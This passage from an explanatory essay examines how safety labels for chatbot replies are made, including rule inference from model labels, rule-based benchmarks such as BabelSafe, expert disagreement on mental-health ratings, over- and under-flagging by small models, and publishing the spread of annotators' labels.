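The inferred rules predicted the models' labels on new responses with an accuracy of 71% to 83% for BeaverTails and 74% to 80% for WildGuardMix. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, which holds for only three of the five models and only on BeaverTails. One version of the method, which produces rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains A and B", found only 48% to 62% of the WildGuardMix responses that the models had labelled unsafe. The rules are a rough and incomplete description of how these models label.

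Two further tests were more encouraging. In the first, Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method correctly identified this difference from their labels. In the second, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe responses to remove the concepts that seemed to affect the labels. The annotators' new labels matched the method's predictions for most edited responses, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

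The human findings come from a different dataset, DICES-350, whose safety ratings Omar and colleagues also used to test models. Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules inferred from each person's labels with those inferred from safety experts' labels, and found three common differences. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The first annotator in the paracetamol example made the same mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but Oesterling and colleagues attribute these last two differences to unclear instructions, which didn't tell annotators how to treat such replies.

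Oesterling and colleagues also compared demographic groups, using the majority label within each group. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. They present this as a difference in values, but it could equally come from an unclear rule about what counts as medical advice. They acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and that unclear rules and different values are often hard to separate.

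They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a vote does not erase minority concerns. Because these rules can only label a text unsafe, any group could make the combined standard stricter but not more permissive. The paracetamol reply might then fail because one group objected to it, even if every other group thought refusing to answer was worse.

### What a written rule settles

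When each label is tied to a written rule, the annotator only has to decide whether a reply breaks the rule, not whether it is harmful. *BabelSafe* takes its rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, covering 13 language settings. To check the labels its five models assigned, the builders sampled 20 items of each of four types in each setting. Ten people judged every sampled item with the rule in front of them.

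| Type of item | Individual judgments that matched the dataset's label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests in more realistic, professional language | 82.8% |
| Requests with added text designed to fool safety filters | 82.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 72.6% |
| All items | 81.6% |

The responses were probably hardest because the builders wrote them to be borderline. Taking the majority of the ten judgments on each response raised agreement with the label from 72.6% to 82.7%, counting ties as mismatches, so about 45 of the 260 responses had no majority supporting their label.

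Majority voting cancels out scattered mistakes. If each person had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority would have matched about 89% of the labels. The actual match was lower, which suggests that on some responses most people read the rule differently from the models, at least four of which had agreed on every label. This check cannot establish whether the people or the models were right. The task required no expertise, so the models may sometimes have applied a rule more carefully than the people did.

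A written rule moves the choice of values to whoever writes the rule. *BabelSafe* says that its labels show whether a text conflicts with a stated rule. The same reply could therefore be correctly labelled safe under one country's rule and unsafe under another's. Using a stated rule helps because annotators who disagree about what is harmful can still agree about what the rule forbids.

The wording of a rule affects how much annotators have to decide for themselves. A rule against stating any dose would settle the paracetamol example. Oesterling and colleagues give an example that leaves much more open to interpretation, a principle from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models that asks for responses encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Two people could agree to follow that principle and still apply very different standards.

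Experts can disagree even when they share a detailed scoring guide. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had a written description of every score and attended a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings. Inter-rater reliability was still poor on every scale, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to users with suicidal thoughts than about responses to users with ADHD.

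The lowest figure was for whether the chatbot had made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2.

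Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect incompatible views of good care, which better measurement cannot resolve. That seems only partly right for this scale. A sentence in the guide stating whether a response must include the reminder would probably have brought many of the scores closer together, much as a clearer codebook did for Nakamura, Tan and Yean, but it would not have persuaded either psychiatrist that the rule was a good one.

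### Models that flag too little or too much

Models also differ in how readily they label something harmful. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) compared three small models' labels for tweets with those in an existing dataset.

| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
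| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr applied the offensive label sparingly, while Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the non-hateful tweets hateful. Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly labelled about 68 others hateful, so its estimate that 43% of the tweets were hateful happened to match the dataset's figure exactly. A researcher who checked only that total would not have found these errors.

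Kotte also tried three alternatives to the plain prompt. One described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety, one told it to act as a simple classification function, and one asked it to reason briefly first. None fixed the errors across models. Reasoning reduced the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly increased it for the other two models. The dataset labels 67.5% of its tweets about abortion as opposed to it. Mistral labelled 43.9% as opposed with the plain prompt and 37.1% with the safety prompt.

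The published prompts changed the model's role or its way of working, but none defined hate speech. Mistral may have applied a broader definition than the dataset's annotators did, in which case some of its "errors" come from the missing definition. The experiment does not show how much a written definition would have helped. Kotte does not claim that the error rates apply to larger models, and all three models in the experiment are out of date.

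If models took sides in disputes about values, they might agree more with some groups of people than with others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They compared the models' labels with those of individual annotators on four datasets about toxic, offensive or polite language. Agreement differed only slightly by annotators' gender, race and education, and the direction of the differences changed between datasets. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the two toxicity datasets.

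How much people disagreed about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would match a given person's label. Brown and colleagues measured this disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same label and, for two labels, 1 when people split evenly. They recognise that part of this result follows from arithmetic. If ten people split five to five, a model can match at most five of them, but if they split nine to one, it can match nine. The finding therefore doesn't show by itself that models and people struggle with the same texts.

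Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because averages across a dataset can hide differences on particular topics. A model's labels could match two groups' labels equally often overall but match only one group's on every question about medical advice.

### One label or a spread of labels

A benchmark builder who thinks an item has several reasonable labels can publish how many annotators chose each one. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that labels from a crowd show the range of reasonable interpretations, which a single label hides. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case and lists public datasets that keep every annotator's label. Plank also argues that assuming one true label affects how researchers collect data, train models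 and evaluate them. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published from 2020 to 2025 and call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

A single label can hide disagreement, as the psychiatrists' scores show. Averaging a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another gives a 3, which matches neither judgment. Publishing both scores would let a developer see that the response satisfies one defensible standard and fails another.

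Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. This is hard to accept for some labels. For example, the email about shredding documents fell within the lawyers' request even if most reviewers would have missed it.

A spread of labels can also mix mistakes with reasonable disagreement. Suppose 30 of 100 people mark the paracetamol reply unsafe, but 20 of them judged the question instead of the reply. Only 10 of the other 80 objected to the reply, so publishing "30% unsafe" would greatly exaggerate the disagreement. Builders need to find and correct such mistakes before they publish the spread. They also need enough annotators, because if three out of five people call a reply safe, the share of the wider population who would do so could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%.

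How a benchmark builder asks the question also matters. Guerdan and colleagues compare requiring annotators to choose one label with letting them select every label they consider reasonable. When annotators must choose one, a 70–30 split could mean that they hold opposing views or that nearly all of them would have accepted either label. Letting them select both can distinguish these cases.

The main practical objection is that a pass-or-fail benchmark has to score the chatbot's response as one or the other, whether or not it gives the paracetamol limit. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said some of their items were truly ambiguous but they still needed a single label for each.

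A benchmark builder may have good reason to settle on one verdict for each reply, but that doesn't justify discarding the individual labels. The builder can publish the spread of labels along with a threshold, such as failing any reply that at least 20% of qualified annotators consider unsafe. If 30% object to a reply about paracetamol after mistaken labels are removed, the reply fails under that threshold but passes by majority vote. The choice of threshold depends on values, but other researchers can apply their own threshold and see which results change.

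What agreement between a model and people means depends on which of these approaches the builder takes.

| What the answer key records | What agreement can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One label, with no written rule | The model tends to make the same choices as these annotators | Whether other careful people would choose differently |
| One label under a written rule | The model applies the rule much as these people do | Whether the rule is a good one, and whether both misread it |
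| A spread of labels | The model predicts how this group divides | Which side is right, if either is |

Raw agreement is a poor measure when a benchmark publishes the spread of people's labels on each item. If 70% of people call a reply safe, a model that always answers "safe" will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that answers "safe" on 70% of runs and "unsafe" on the rest reproduces the spread exactly, but it matches a randomly chosen person only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Comparing the model's proportions with the people's on each item is a better test.
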